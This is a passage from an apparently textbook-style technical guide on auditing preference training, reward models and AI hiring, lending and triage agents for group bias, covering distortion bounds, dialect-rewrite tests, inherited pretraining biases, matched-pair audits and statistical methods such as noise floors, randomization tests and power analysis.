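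Disagreement between raters matters little if it is only carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, preference learning ranks responses by average welfare when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That describes slips of attention reasonably well, but not raters who have been out of work themselves and care about one response in particular. They also prove that, in general, no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

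### How much welfare preference training can lose

This impossibility result does not show how large the loss is. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) divide the best average welfare any permitted policy could achieve by the average welfare the trained policy achieves. They call the worst-case value of this ratio the distortion. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 5 means that, in the worst case, people could have been five times as well off on average.

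The analysis assumes that people choose somewhat at random but more consistently when more is at stake, so the consistency of their choices indicates how strongly they prefer an option. In the example with gains of 1 and losses of 10, if the 60 percent who gain choose A 73 percent of the time and those who lose almost never do, A gets about 44 percent of the vote (0.6 × 0.73) and loses, which is the right result.

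When each person makes only one comparison, preference data can fail to show which response gives people the most welfare on average. Suppose each person's welfare from a response lies between 0 and 1, and a person comparing the best possible response with the worst chooses correctly with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k)), where k measures their consistency and equals 10. One special response gives 31.6 percent of people a welfare of 1 and everyone else 0. Each of the other responses gives that 31.6 percent 0 and everyone else 0.1. Every comparison then splits exactly 50 to 50 across the population, so no method that gets one comparison per person can identify the special response, even though its average welfare is 4.6 times that of any other.

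By pushing this construction to its limit, Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per person no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) ÷ (1 − exp(−k))

This is about 1.1 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because it becomes harder to infer from their votes how strong their preferences are.

Standard preference training has a higher worst-case distortion than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion is between roughly k and a multiple of k². With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in k. Direct preference optimisation does equally badly in this analysis. Nash learning, an alternative, achieves the minimum by searching for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

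The exponential result depends on an unusual situation in which nearly all of the raters' comparisons include one response, c. The reward model therefore learns a lot about how a and b each compare with c, but very little about how they compare with each other. It ranks b above a, although a is far better on average. This error matters because the policy can't simply write c instead. The starting model almost never writes c, and the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so the policy ends up favoring b over a.

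A 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", largely removes this worst case. According to Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the reply shows that distortion grows only in proportion to k if the compared responses come from the starting model and developers cap extreme rewards. An assessor can easily check whether raters compared responses that the model being trained would write. Preference data bought elsewhere, or collected from a much older model, may fail this check.

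All of these bounds concern the average person, and a policy can do well on average while making some groups worse off. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into a single simulated vote. They compared how well policies that served the coffees in different proportions satisfied six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Compared with serving the coffees at random, the two methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.28 and 1.25 with these methods and 1.12 with random serving.

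A method that took group membership into account reduced this to 1.08. The experiment was very different from work on language models, and Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups for their unusual tastes, so the size of the effect may not be typical. The method also suits coffee better than hiring, because people who drink the coffee can rate it, whereas a hiring agent that adapted to different groups of recruiters would still have no information about what applicants want.

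### Recording who judged and who was never asked

An audit of the preference data starts with a record of each comparison. The record should include a code for the rater, any group characteristics the rater chose to share, the language, the exact instructions, and which model wrote each response.

The instructions matter because raters with different instructions are in effect different groups. In Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both, then used them to score pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7 percent of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4 percent, and the one trained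 on both in 25.1 percent, a compromise that no rater had been asked to make.

If the developer kept no such records, the same paper's method can still reveal that something is missing. It fits a range of possible rewards to each response instead of a single number, then calculates what share of the variation the text explains. In one version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share suggests that raters applied different standards, but it doesn't show who disagreed with whom.

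The next step is to compare each group's share of the comparisons with its share of the people the agent will affect. Counting raters isn't enough, since a few fast workers may supply most of the data. *Whose?* describes how this happens when developers seek out the people who give the most detailed judgements. For example, a senior professor writes 800-word reviews, while an equally expert postdoc writes 400-word ones at midnight after a 60-hour week. A developer who treats length as a sign of quality will collect more from the professor and learn the postdoc's preferences poorly. Asking the questions the model is most uncertain about can also leave small groups out. The textbook's remedy is stratified sampling, which sets a minimum number of comparisons for every group, even though some of those comparisons will be less informative.

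A representative sample does not always preserve a minority preference. Suppose people who prefer B make up 30 percent of those affected but supply only 10 percent of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap then rises from 0.85 to ln 9 = 2.2. With β at 1, B's share of the policy's responses falls from 30 percent to 10, and correcting the sample restores it to 30. With β at 0.1, B's share is only 0.02 percent even with a perfectly representative sample, because the loss comes from averaging people's preferences.

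Preference data leaves out some people's judgments entirely. Recruiters and paid raters judge assessments of job applicants, but applicants rarely do. A developer could pay 200 former applicants, including some with employment gaps, to compare assessments of other people's applications. Because the applications aren't their own, they would be less tempted to favor whatever would get them an interview. Their answers are most useful as a test set, kept out of the training data.

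### Comparing reward accuracy by group

Reward accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. To compare groups, the assessor calculates it separately for each group's raters, using comparisons from people whose judgements were not used in training.

Small samples are a common problem. If the reward model's accuracy is 80 percent for one group and 74 percent for another, and each group supplied 1,000 independent comparisons, the difference is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With 100 comparisons per group, it is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Groups may also differ in how much their members agree. A reward model can't match everyone's choices when people contradict one another, so lower accuracy for a group doesn't necessarily mean the model is flawed. Having several people from each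 group judge the same pairs shows how accurate the model could have been.

Comparing average scores instead of accuracy requires no raters, but the results are hard to interpret. Song and colleagues did this in the first benchmark of group fairness in reward models. They defined eight groups by academic field, such as physicists and economists, and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given title, and the response was the real abstract. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, Song and colleagues reasoned that a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

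None of the eight reward models scored all the fields equally. Each showed statistically significant differences between at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields, and most ranked the fields in much the same way. Song and colleagues divided the largest difference between fields by each model's average score and got figures from 9.78 percent to 262.89 percent. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a general test of reward model quality, had the smallest figures. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that better reward models are also fairer.

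That suggestion is weak because it relies on differences measured as a percentage of the mean reward, and the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. If two fields have average rewards of 1 and 3, the difference is 100 percent of their mean. Adding 10 to every score changes no ranking but reduces that figure to 17 percent. One model in the benchmark has a negative figure, presumably because its average score was below zero. On a statistic that doesn't depend on the zero point, the top-ranked model had the second-largest differences between fields.

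A higher average score for economics does not necessarily give economists better answers. Suppose the reward model adds 5 points to every response to one prompt. Training multiplies the probability of each of those responses by the same factor, exp(5 ÷ β), and the factor cancels because probabilities must add up to 1. Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the ideal policy. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, argue that unequal score levels do push a policy towards some kinds of data, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. They could be right about real training, where an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. Levels would also matter if a developer kept only the training examples that scored above a common cutoff. The benchmark measured neither effect, and academic fields are not groups that discrimination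 law protects. It does show that reward levels vary by subject, which is a reason to test further.

### Scoring matched texts

A more direct test is to change only the dialect of a text, or a mention of group membership in it, and compare the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, did this for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, leaving 1,843 items. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and both responses in African American Language, applying ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling words as they are pronounced.

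All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, with a range from 1 to 7, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Small changes could reverse which response scored higher. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the prompt was rewritten without "is" and the possessive ending, and the responses were rewritten too, the model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

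The second experiment compared the scores of the two versions of each response. Every reward model scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer in mainstream English.

It is less clear whether that shows a bias against the dialect. Speakers rated the text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so a reward model could be scoring the text lower because it reads oddly. The pattern disappeared when Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. However, most of those texts came from social media and had no prompt,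 and reward models are not built to score such text. There is therefore good evidence that these models are less accurate on rewritten text, but not that they are biased against the dialect in general.

Whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect is also debatable. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect instead of standard English. For a hiring agent, how it treats applicants who write in the dialect matters more than whether it replies in the dialect.

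To test this, the assessor puts the dialect in the prompt and leaves the possible responses alone. Let x₁ be an application whose personal statement is in mainstream English, and x₂ the same application with the statement in African American Language. For each, the reward model scores one assessment that recommends an interview and one that recommends rejection. The quantity of interest is

Δ = [r(x₁, interview) − r(x₁, reject)] − [r(x₂, interview) − r(x₂, reject)]

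Subtracting within each application removes any bonus that the reward model gives to every response about that application, which avoids the problem with average scores. If Δ is 0.05 and β is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the first applicant's odds of an interview, relative to the second's, by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. If the starting model treated the two alike and the second applicant has a 50 percent chance of an interview after training, the first has a 62 percent chance.

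The same calculation works for a mention of sex, religion or disability. The result is more reliable if native speakers write the dialect versions. A third version with as many unusual spellings, but no dialect, shows how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar text in general. The two assessments should be about equally long, because reward models are known to favour longer responses. The assessor should also try several wordings of each.

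### What the reward model inherits from pretraining

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, whose leanings it can inherit, so a gap in scores between matched texts may not come from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every item in its vocabulary as the answer.

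The reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations. One developer had trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same preference data, and their top answers were versions of "Freedom" and "Love" respectively. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before preference training.

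More preference data narrowed the difference but did not reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early, stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never closed. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more largely overcame it, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that much training. A large gap also remained in a published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

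These are differences in values, and the experiments did not test whether they disadvantage any group. They plausibly could, because a reward model that favours the vocabulary of achievement might score praise for a "decisive" candidate above praise for an "empathetic" one, the adjectives that marked Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés. But the experiments used one-word answers, which are very different from written assessments, so this effect would need to be tested directly.

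If a vendor moves its agent to a new base model but keeps the same preference data, it has a new reward model. A past audit no longer covers it, because its score gaps between matched texts may differ from the old model's. If the developer can train two small reward models on the same comparisons from different base models, testing both on the matched texts can help locate the source of a gap. A gap that appears in only one of them probably comes from its base model, while a gap that appears in both could come from the raters or from something the base models share.

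### Checking whether the trained policy inherits the gap

Applicants deal with the policy, and never with the reward model. Written in log odds, the formula for ideal training links the two. When the choice is between recommending an interview and recommending rejection,

log odds after training = log odds before training + (reward difference ÷ β)

Suppose the starting model recommends interviews for 55 percent of applications in mainstream English and 50 percent of matched applications in African American Language, a gap of 0.2 in log odds. If the reward model has a Δ of 0.02 in the same direction and β is 0.1, training adds another 0.2, and the rates become about 60 and 50 percent. If Δ is −0.02, training cancels the original gap and both rates are 50 percent. In that case, removing the reward gap would make the agent less fair, because training would no longer cancel the original gap.

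Reward gaps can also mislead because their effect depends on which responses the policy actually produces. The low scores that Mire and colleagues found for responses in African American Language will hardly change a policy that almost never writes such responses. In the worst case that Gölz and colleagues constructed, the reward model correctly gives its top score to the best response, but the policy can't reach that response, so an error further down the ranking determines what it does.

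The experiments do little to settle how often these mathematical reasons for doubt matter. Mire and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Gopinadh and colleagues all studied reward models without using them to train a policy. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for expecting some connection, by proving that fairness constraints on a reward model carry over to the policy in penalised training. A reward gap is therefore a good reason to examine the policy, but it is a poor estimate of how unfair the policy will be.

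The check is to run the same matched applications through the starting model and the trained policy, many times each, and compare the gaps in interview rates. If the gap widens during training by about as much as the formula predicts, the reward model is the likely cause. If the gap was there from the start and hardly changes, better preference data would help only if it actively pushed against the gap. If the gap widens in a way the rewards can't explain, the likely cause is the training procedure or a later stage, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

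Developers who use direct preference optimisation can inspect each response's implied reward instead of a reward model's score. The implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. The calculation needs both models, so a vendor that has discarded the starting model can't do it. Mire and colleagues scored several of their 17 models with such ratios, and some of those models also lost accuracy on the rewritten text.

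## Running a matched-pair audit of an agent's decisions

Employers who cannot see a vendor's training data can still test the agent by giving it the same application under different names and comparing its decisions. Social scientists developed this method, the correspondence audit, to study human employers. In the best-known audit, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans and counted the replies.

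Because names are assigned to résumés at random, the two sets of résumés are equally good on average. A gap in replies too large to be luck must therefore come from the names. The design estimates the average effect of a name on one decision by one set of employers. It doesn't measure effects at later stages, such as the interview.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest class and immigration status as well as race and sex. Morla and colleagues checked this for AgentFairBench, whose hiring, lending and medical triage tests signal race and sex by name alone. Ten people and four models identified the intended race of every name, but the class that raters inferred from the names followed race closely. Two of the models judged the Hispanic names to be immigrants' names in 70 and 100 percent of their ratings, compared with at most 10 percent for the Black and white names.

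If an agent rejects a woman because her name makes it treat her as poor, she has still lost the interview because of her name, and the reason may hardly matter to her. But the assessor can't report the result as an effect of race alone, and the audit does little to help Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race.

Using many names per group, including names with different class associations, reduces the problem. Morla and colleagues used five per group, which is too few to separate the effect of a group from the effects of its particular names. When they left out each first name in turn, the average spread between groups changed by up to 3.29 points out of 100 in one hiring test, so individual names can affect the result considerably.

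### Setting up the audit

An agent is easier to audit than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under six names would notice, but an agent can judge each one in a separate session, with no memory of the others. It can also judge exactly the same input again, which shows how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

The assessor first writes the cases, or takes real ones and removes whatever identifies the person. Borderline cases are the most useful, because a name can rarely change the decision about a hopeless applicant or an outstanding one. In AgentFairBench's hiring tests, Anthropic's Haiku model advanced 99.3 percent of the applicants meant to be clearly good, 50.7 percent of the borderline ones and 0.2 percent of the clearly bad ones. But in lending, it approved 93.8 percent of the borderline applications, which left little room for a name to make a difference.

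Somebody who does the job should review the cases. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases for Morla and colleagues objected to testing a yes-or-no decision, because triage ranks patients by priority and does not turn them away. The cases also need realistic detail, because an instruction against bias can work on a bare profile and fail on a more detailed one.

Next, the assessor changes one signal and keeps everything else the same. The assessor drops cases where this isn't possible, such as those involving pregnancy when the signal is sex. A useful control replaces the name with another from the same group, because any change of name may affect the model's decision.

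Every input should then go through the agent at least twice, even when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is zero. Morla and colleagues sent one model the same request three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

Before looking at any results, the assessor should write down which groups to compare, which statistic to use and how many tests to run. With 34 tests at the usual 5 percent level, an agent with no bias would produce 1.7 false positives on average. Morla and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. They also changed their plan after seeing that it counted some of the data twice. They disclosed that four results passed under the new plan and six would have passed under the old one, so readers can judge the change.

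With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the test compares how often the agent favors each group in the pairs it splits. Suppose the payroll agent judges 1,000 pairs of matched applications and splits 60, advancing only the man in 40 and only the woman in 20. If sex made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way. A result at least as lopsided as 40 to 20 would occur about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in selection rates is 20 out of 1,000, or two percentage points. Random variation in the agent's answers adds splits equally in both directions, so it makes a real bias harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

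### Why six groups look unequal by chance

Comparing scores across several groups takes more care, and AgentFairBench is a good example because its first version got this wrong. Each of its profiles appears under six kinds of name, one for every combination of white, Black or Hispanic with male or female. Morla and colleagues model the score from a single call as

score = μ + α + β + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is how much stronger or weaker the profile is than average, β is the effect of the name's group, and ε is random variation from call to call. For example, if μ is 60, α is +12, β is −2 and ε is +3, the score is 73. The audit tests whether β is the same for all six groups.

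The first version of AgentFairBench measured disparity by subtracting the lowest of the six scores for each profile from the highest and averaging the result over profiles. It measured noise by running the same input twice and taking the difference. It then divided the disparity by the noise, got about 2.4, and treated that ratio as evidence of a substantial disparity.

But six scores spread out more than two even when they differ only by chance, because more draws make an unusually high or low score more likely. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gap between two draws is 1.13σ and the average gap between the highest and lowest of six is 2.53σ. The ratio is 2.25 even with no disparity, so nearly all of the supposed effect came from comparing six scores instead of two.

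The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If an agent advances each version of a profile with probability π, whatever the name, then

chance that two decisions differ = 2π(1 − π)

chance that six decisions are not all the same = 1 − π⁶ − (1 − π)⁶

When π is 0.1, an agent that ignores names completely will give different decisions on 18 percent of profiles across two identical runs, and on 47 percent across the six versions. An assessor who compares these rates will find about 2.6 times as much disagreement across the versions, even though the names had no effect.

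### Measuring the noise floor

The remedy is to compare the spread of the six real scores with the spread of six scores that differ only by noise. Morla and colleagues ran each input two or three times and measured how far the scores for each profile differed from their average. They used these differences to simulate six scores for the same profile with no group effect, and calculated the spread as the highest score minus the lowest. The noise floor is the average spread across simulations. The observed spread divided by the noise floor should be close to 1 if names make no difference.

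The correction removed most of the apparent disparity. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, including some that the main results leave out, 32 had an uncorrected ratio above 1, but only 10 had a corrected ratio above 1.

The noise floor has to reflect how much the model's decisions vary across repeated runs of each profile. Morla and colleagues at first pooled the noise from profiles with stable decisions and profiles with variable ones, which made the floor too high and could have hidden a real disparity. The ratio also becomes unreliable when a model gives almost identical outputs on every run, because the floor is then close to zero. This happened in 11 of the 34 cells in the main results, all with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model.

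### Testing whether one group keeps coming last

The spread shows how far apart the scores are, but not whether the same group consistently scores lower. A randomization test checks this by shuffling the group labels within each profile. If names make no difference, any arrangement of the labels is as likely as the real one.

Suppose an agent scores four applications, each under both a man's name and a woman's name, and the man's version scores higher by 2, 1, 3 and 2 points. Swapping the labels on an application reverses its difference, so there are 16 possible arrangements. Only the two in which the same gender always scores higher give an average gap as large as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, which is weak evidence. If ten applications all favored the same gender, it would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002, even if every difference were small.

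With six groups and dozens of profiles there are too many arrangements to list, so Morla and colleagues drew 10,000 at random for each cell. They calculated each group's average score and took the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

The test does not require the noise to follow a bell curve or to be equally large for every profile, but the statistic must depend on which label goes with which score. Shuffling labels within a profile cannot change its highest or lowest score, so a test on the spread between them would always return a p-value of 1.

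### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama. They used 24 profiles for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage. Depending on the prompt, the model decided directly, read some inconsequential extra instructions, reasoned first, imagined a panel discussion, or could ask for more information.

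The randomization test found a consistent ordering of the groups in four of the 34 cells, all in hiring. The cells were Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable imagining a panel. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100, and names coded as white and male scored lowest each time. None of these four cells had an unusually wide spread, because a two-point shift is too small to distinguish from noise on any one profile and shows only in the averages.

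Two other cells, both with Llama, had the opposite pattern. The spreads were 1.89 and 2.40 times the noise floor, but no group consistently came first or last. Morla and colleagues call this scatter rather than disparity. That is right about average outcomes, but if a score changes with the name by more than noise can explain, the treatment is still unequal. The agent might favour one group for one job and another group for the next. The evidence for this is weak here because Llama's noise varied enormously between profiles in both cells, which made the noise floor unreliable.

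Another reason for caution is that the ratios could have missed small disparities in 11 cells. In those cells, the spread of the six scores was reliably smaller than the noise floor. This should not happen when scores differ only by noise, so the floor was probably too high.

The finding about white men is also less secure than four out of four suggests. The randomization test shows that the groups differ, but it doesn't identify which group differs from the rest. In a fifth hiring cell that just missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest, and the gap of 4.54 points was the largest in the study. Morla and colleagues also split the profiles into the original half and a half they added later, and white men came last in both. If the order is random, the probability of that result is 1 in 36, assuming somebody had singled out white men beforehand. The probability that any one group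 comes last in both halves is 1 in 6.

### How many cases an audit needs

A finding of no difference means little unless the audit could have detected one. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. To estimate it, the assessor repeatedly simulates scores with a known effect, runs the planned test on each set and counts how often the test detects the effect. Morla and colleagues did this for an effect on one of six groups, measured in standard deviations of the model's noise. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is 2.5 points.

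| Profiles | Runs of each input | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 33% | 77% |
| 12 | 3 | 48% | 92% |
| 24 | 2 | 66% | 98% |
| 36 | 3 | 97% | over 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 97% | over 98% |

The lending and triage tests found no group effect, but they mostly used 12 profiles and two or three runs. That result is fairly good evidence against a large effect, at least where the model's decisions had room to vary, but weak evidence against a moderate one. For future audits, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles and three runs, which comes to 648 calls per prompt with six groups. A run of 1,080 calls with Haiku cost about $2.20, so with a model that cheap, most of an audit's cost is in writing good cases.

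Twenty-four profiles are also too few to represent the applicants an employer will see, even if the model judges each profile many times. Morla and colleagues chose their profiles to cover easy and hard decisions, so the results can't be read as rates for any real pool of applicants.

A larger limit is that AgentFairBench hardly tests agents, because every decision comes from a single prompt. The panel is one model simulating two speakers, and when the model requests more information, it receives none. Since no tool runs, the benchmark can't detect a biased classifier or an agent that searches harder for evidence against some applicants. To detect these problems, an employer should run each matched application through the complete system it plans to use and save the tool calls along with the decisions.

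### Direction and size in other audits

Rozado gave 20 models pairs of documents, such as two job evaluations or two mortgage applications, and had them choose one person from each pair. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank that campaigns against racial and sex preferences, published the results. When being chosen was desirable, the models picked the woman in 56.4 percent of 23,983 decisions. They picked her 54.1 percent of the time when the documents included names but no line stating gender. When being chosen was undesirable, as in a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man 51.3 percent of the time.

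Differences between ethnic groups were tiny. The models chose white candidates slightly less often for desirable outcomes, and this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity.

These findings suit the institute's position, but the design is sound on the main point. The models judged every pair twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time, so neither the quality of the documents nor their order can explain the preference for women. Order had a slightly larger effect than gender, and the first person listed won 57.2 percent of the time. Rozado also published every prompt and answer.

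However, a forced choice makes a small bias look larger. If two candidates are equally good and their scores vary randomly, an advantage of only 0.23 standard deviations wins 56.4 percent of comparisons. That advantage would hardly change who passes if the agent scored applicants one at a time and most were far from the cutoff. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models were closer to parity when they assessed résumés individually. Employers should therefore test pairwise rankings if they use them, and should not take the 56.4 percent as an estimate of their own gap if they don't.

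Some audits report how often decisions change but not in which direction. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) studied models that grade call-centre workers by answering questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer. They took 3,000 real transcripts and changed the worker's name, religion or politeness, or added background such as past performance scores. Across 18 models, between 5.4 and 13.0 percent of grades flipped. Adding information about past performance flipped the most, up to 16.4 percent.

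That is a good reason to keep old scores out of the prompt, but it doesn't show whether women or minority workers got worse grades. Neither of the study's two measures, the flip rate and the average absolute difference between scores, shows which way the scores moved, and noise alone makes both greater than zero. Some of the changes are also debatable as tests of fairness, since an employer might reasonably want to reward a worker for sounding more sympathetic.

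The most worrying results come from medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases from the anonymised records of a Boston hospital. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's sex and invented first name. Five models rated each case's urgency on a five-level scale. The table's third column gives the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did.

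| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Woman less urgent ÷ man less urgent | Pairs with different ratings after removing name, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews attribute the flips in the second column to the change of sex, because identical inputs produced different ratings in only 2 of 499 cases. But they ran that check only on Gemini. The last column is a better guide to the other models. Removing the name, age and sex should make the two versions of a pair identical, so any remaining flips are probably noise. On this reading, noise could account for nearly all of the flips in DeepSeek and Mistral, and Nemotron's ratings are erratic.

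In a control test with DeepSeek, replacing a patient's name with another from the same sex and race changed the rating in 9.9 percent of cases, almost as often as when the sex was changed too.

DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8 percent of pairs and the man in about 4 percent, a difference that noise can't explain across more than 9,000 pairs. When only the name changed, the two rates were almost equal. The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini had a weaker bias of the same kind. For Nemotron, the net difference was about two percentage points in women's favour, despite its very high flip rate. An assessor who ranked these models by flip rate would rank Nemotron worst and overlook DeepSeek, which most clearly disadvantages women.

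Changing a patient from a man to a woman tended to lower DeepSeek's urgency rating, but a check on outcomes would also have missed this. Among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same rating, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so the ratings were about equally well calibrated for the two sexes.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found a difference in the same direction in French data. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, they fine-tuned four models on real emergency department records, then changed the patient's sex in the triage notes. The models gave lower severity ratings when the patient was female. Young and Matthews put this difference at about 2.1 percent, well below DeepSeek's on their own cases. Young and Matthews deliberately included more of the most severe cases than the hospital normally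 sees, so their percentages do not predict how often a hospital's patients would be affected. Their models also worked from short written summaries, whereas a triage nurse can see how ill a patient looks.

Women did slightly better than men in Rozado's desirable decisions, and worse in some models' triage ratings. The direction varies even within hiring, since the salary estimates Keita and colleagues collected were higher for men. An employer or hospital can't infer the direction of a bias from another task or model, so it should use a test that would detect bias in either direction.

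### When an audit searches for disparities

In all of these audits, the researchers chose their cases before seeing how the models would respond. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, instead searched for cases that produce a disparity. They extended the earlier work in which GPT-4o played characters from different social groups. They took 268 activities from an American time-use survey and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable choices. GPT-5.4 then played 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose what each character would do.

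If the groups' choices did not differ significantly, GPT-5.4 wrote a new scenario with the previous result as feedback, up to three times. Alexander and colleagues started with 804 combinations of activity and characteristic and ended up with 506 scenarios that showed a disparity. In one, every non-binary character made their own name tag for a class, while half of the men took a printed one. In another, only a quarter of the very conservative characters answered the census online at once, while all the other characters did.

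The 506 figure does not estimate how common such disparities are, as Alexander and colleagues acknowledge. They did not adjust the 5 percent threshold for repeated attempts. If the groups never differed, three attempts would still produce at least one significant result in 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent, of combinations, which is about 115 out of 804. A fourth attempt would raise that to about 150. Since 506 is far more, most of the disparities are probably not flukes, but the original runs can't show which ones are flukes.

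The search also exaggerates the size of the disparities. With six racial groups of 20 characters each and an evenly divided choice, the highest and lowest groups will differ by about 28 percentage points by chance alone. Alexander and colleagues' significance test allows for this, so a scenario needs a considerably larger gap to pass. In the scenarios that pass, chance will tend to have added to any real difference, so the gaps should shrink when someone reruns those scenarios with new characters.

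Alexander and colleagues reran 306 scenarios on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The groups kept the same relative order in 92.8 percent of scenarios with Gemini and 94.1 percent with Qwen, so chance is a poor explanation for most of these cases. But both models played the same characters, whose personalities and preferences GPT-5.4 had written. If GPT-5.4 described its non-binary characters as private people, any competent model would have them avoid a crowded desk. The agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that they share a stereotype.

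Like the work with GPT-4o, the atlas has models play people rather than judge them, so it is more relevant to a personal agent that guesses what its user wants than to hiring. If such an agent assumed that Native American users prefer informal arrangements, it might phone a clinic for them when it would have booked online for someone else, leaving them without a written record.

Alexander and colleagues found little public agreement about which disparities matter. They showed 500 Americans pairs of cases and asked which case more urgently needed a review. On the pairs that many participants saw, they agreed 52.9 percent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Some dismissed a disparity because it matched their own stereotype. When female characters were quicker than male ones to set off an alarm at a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look frightened, and another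 found it realistic.

Searching is still a sensible way to find problems that nobody thought to test for, provided the assessor confirms them on new data. For the payroll agent, the assessor could use one set of applications to find which signals seem to matter, such as a surname, an employment gap or a writing style. The assessor would then settle on the hypothesis and the test, write new applications with new names, and report only the results from the second set.

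## Finding where in the tool chain a gap arises

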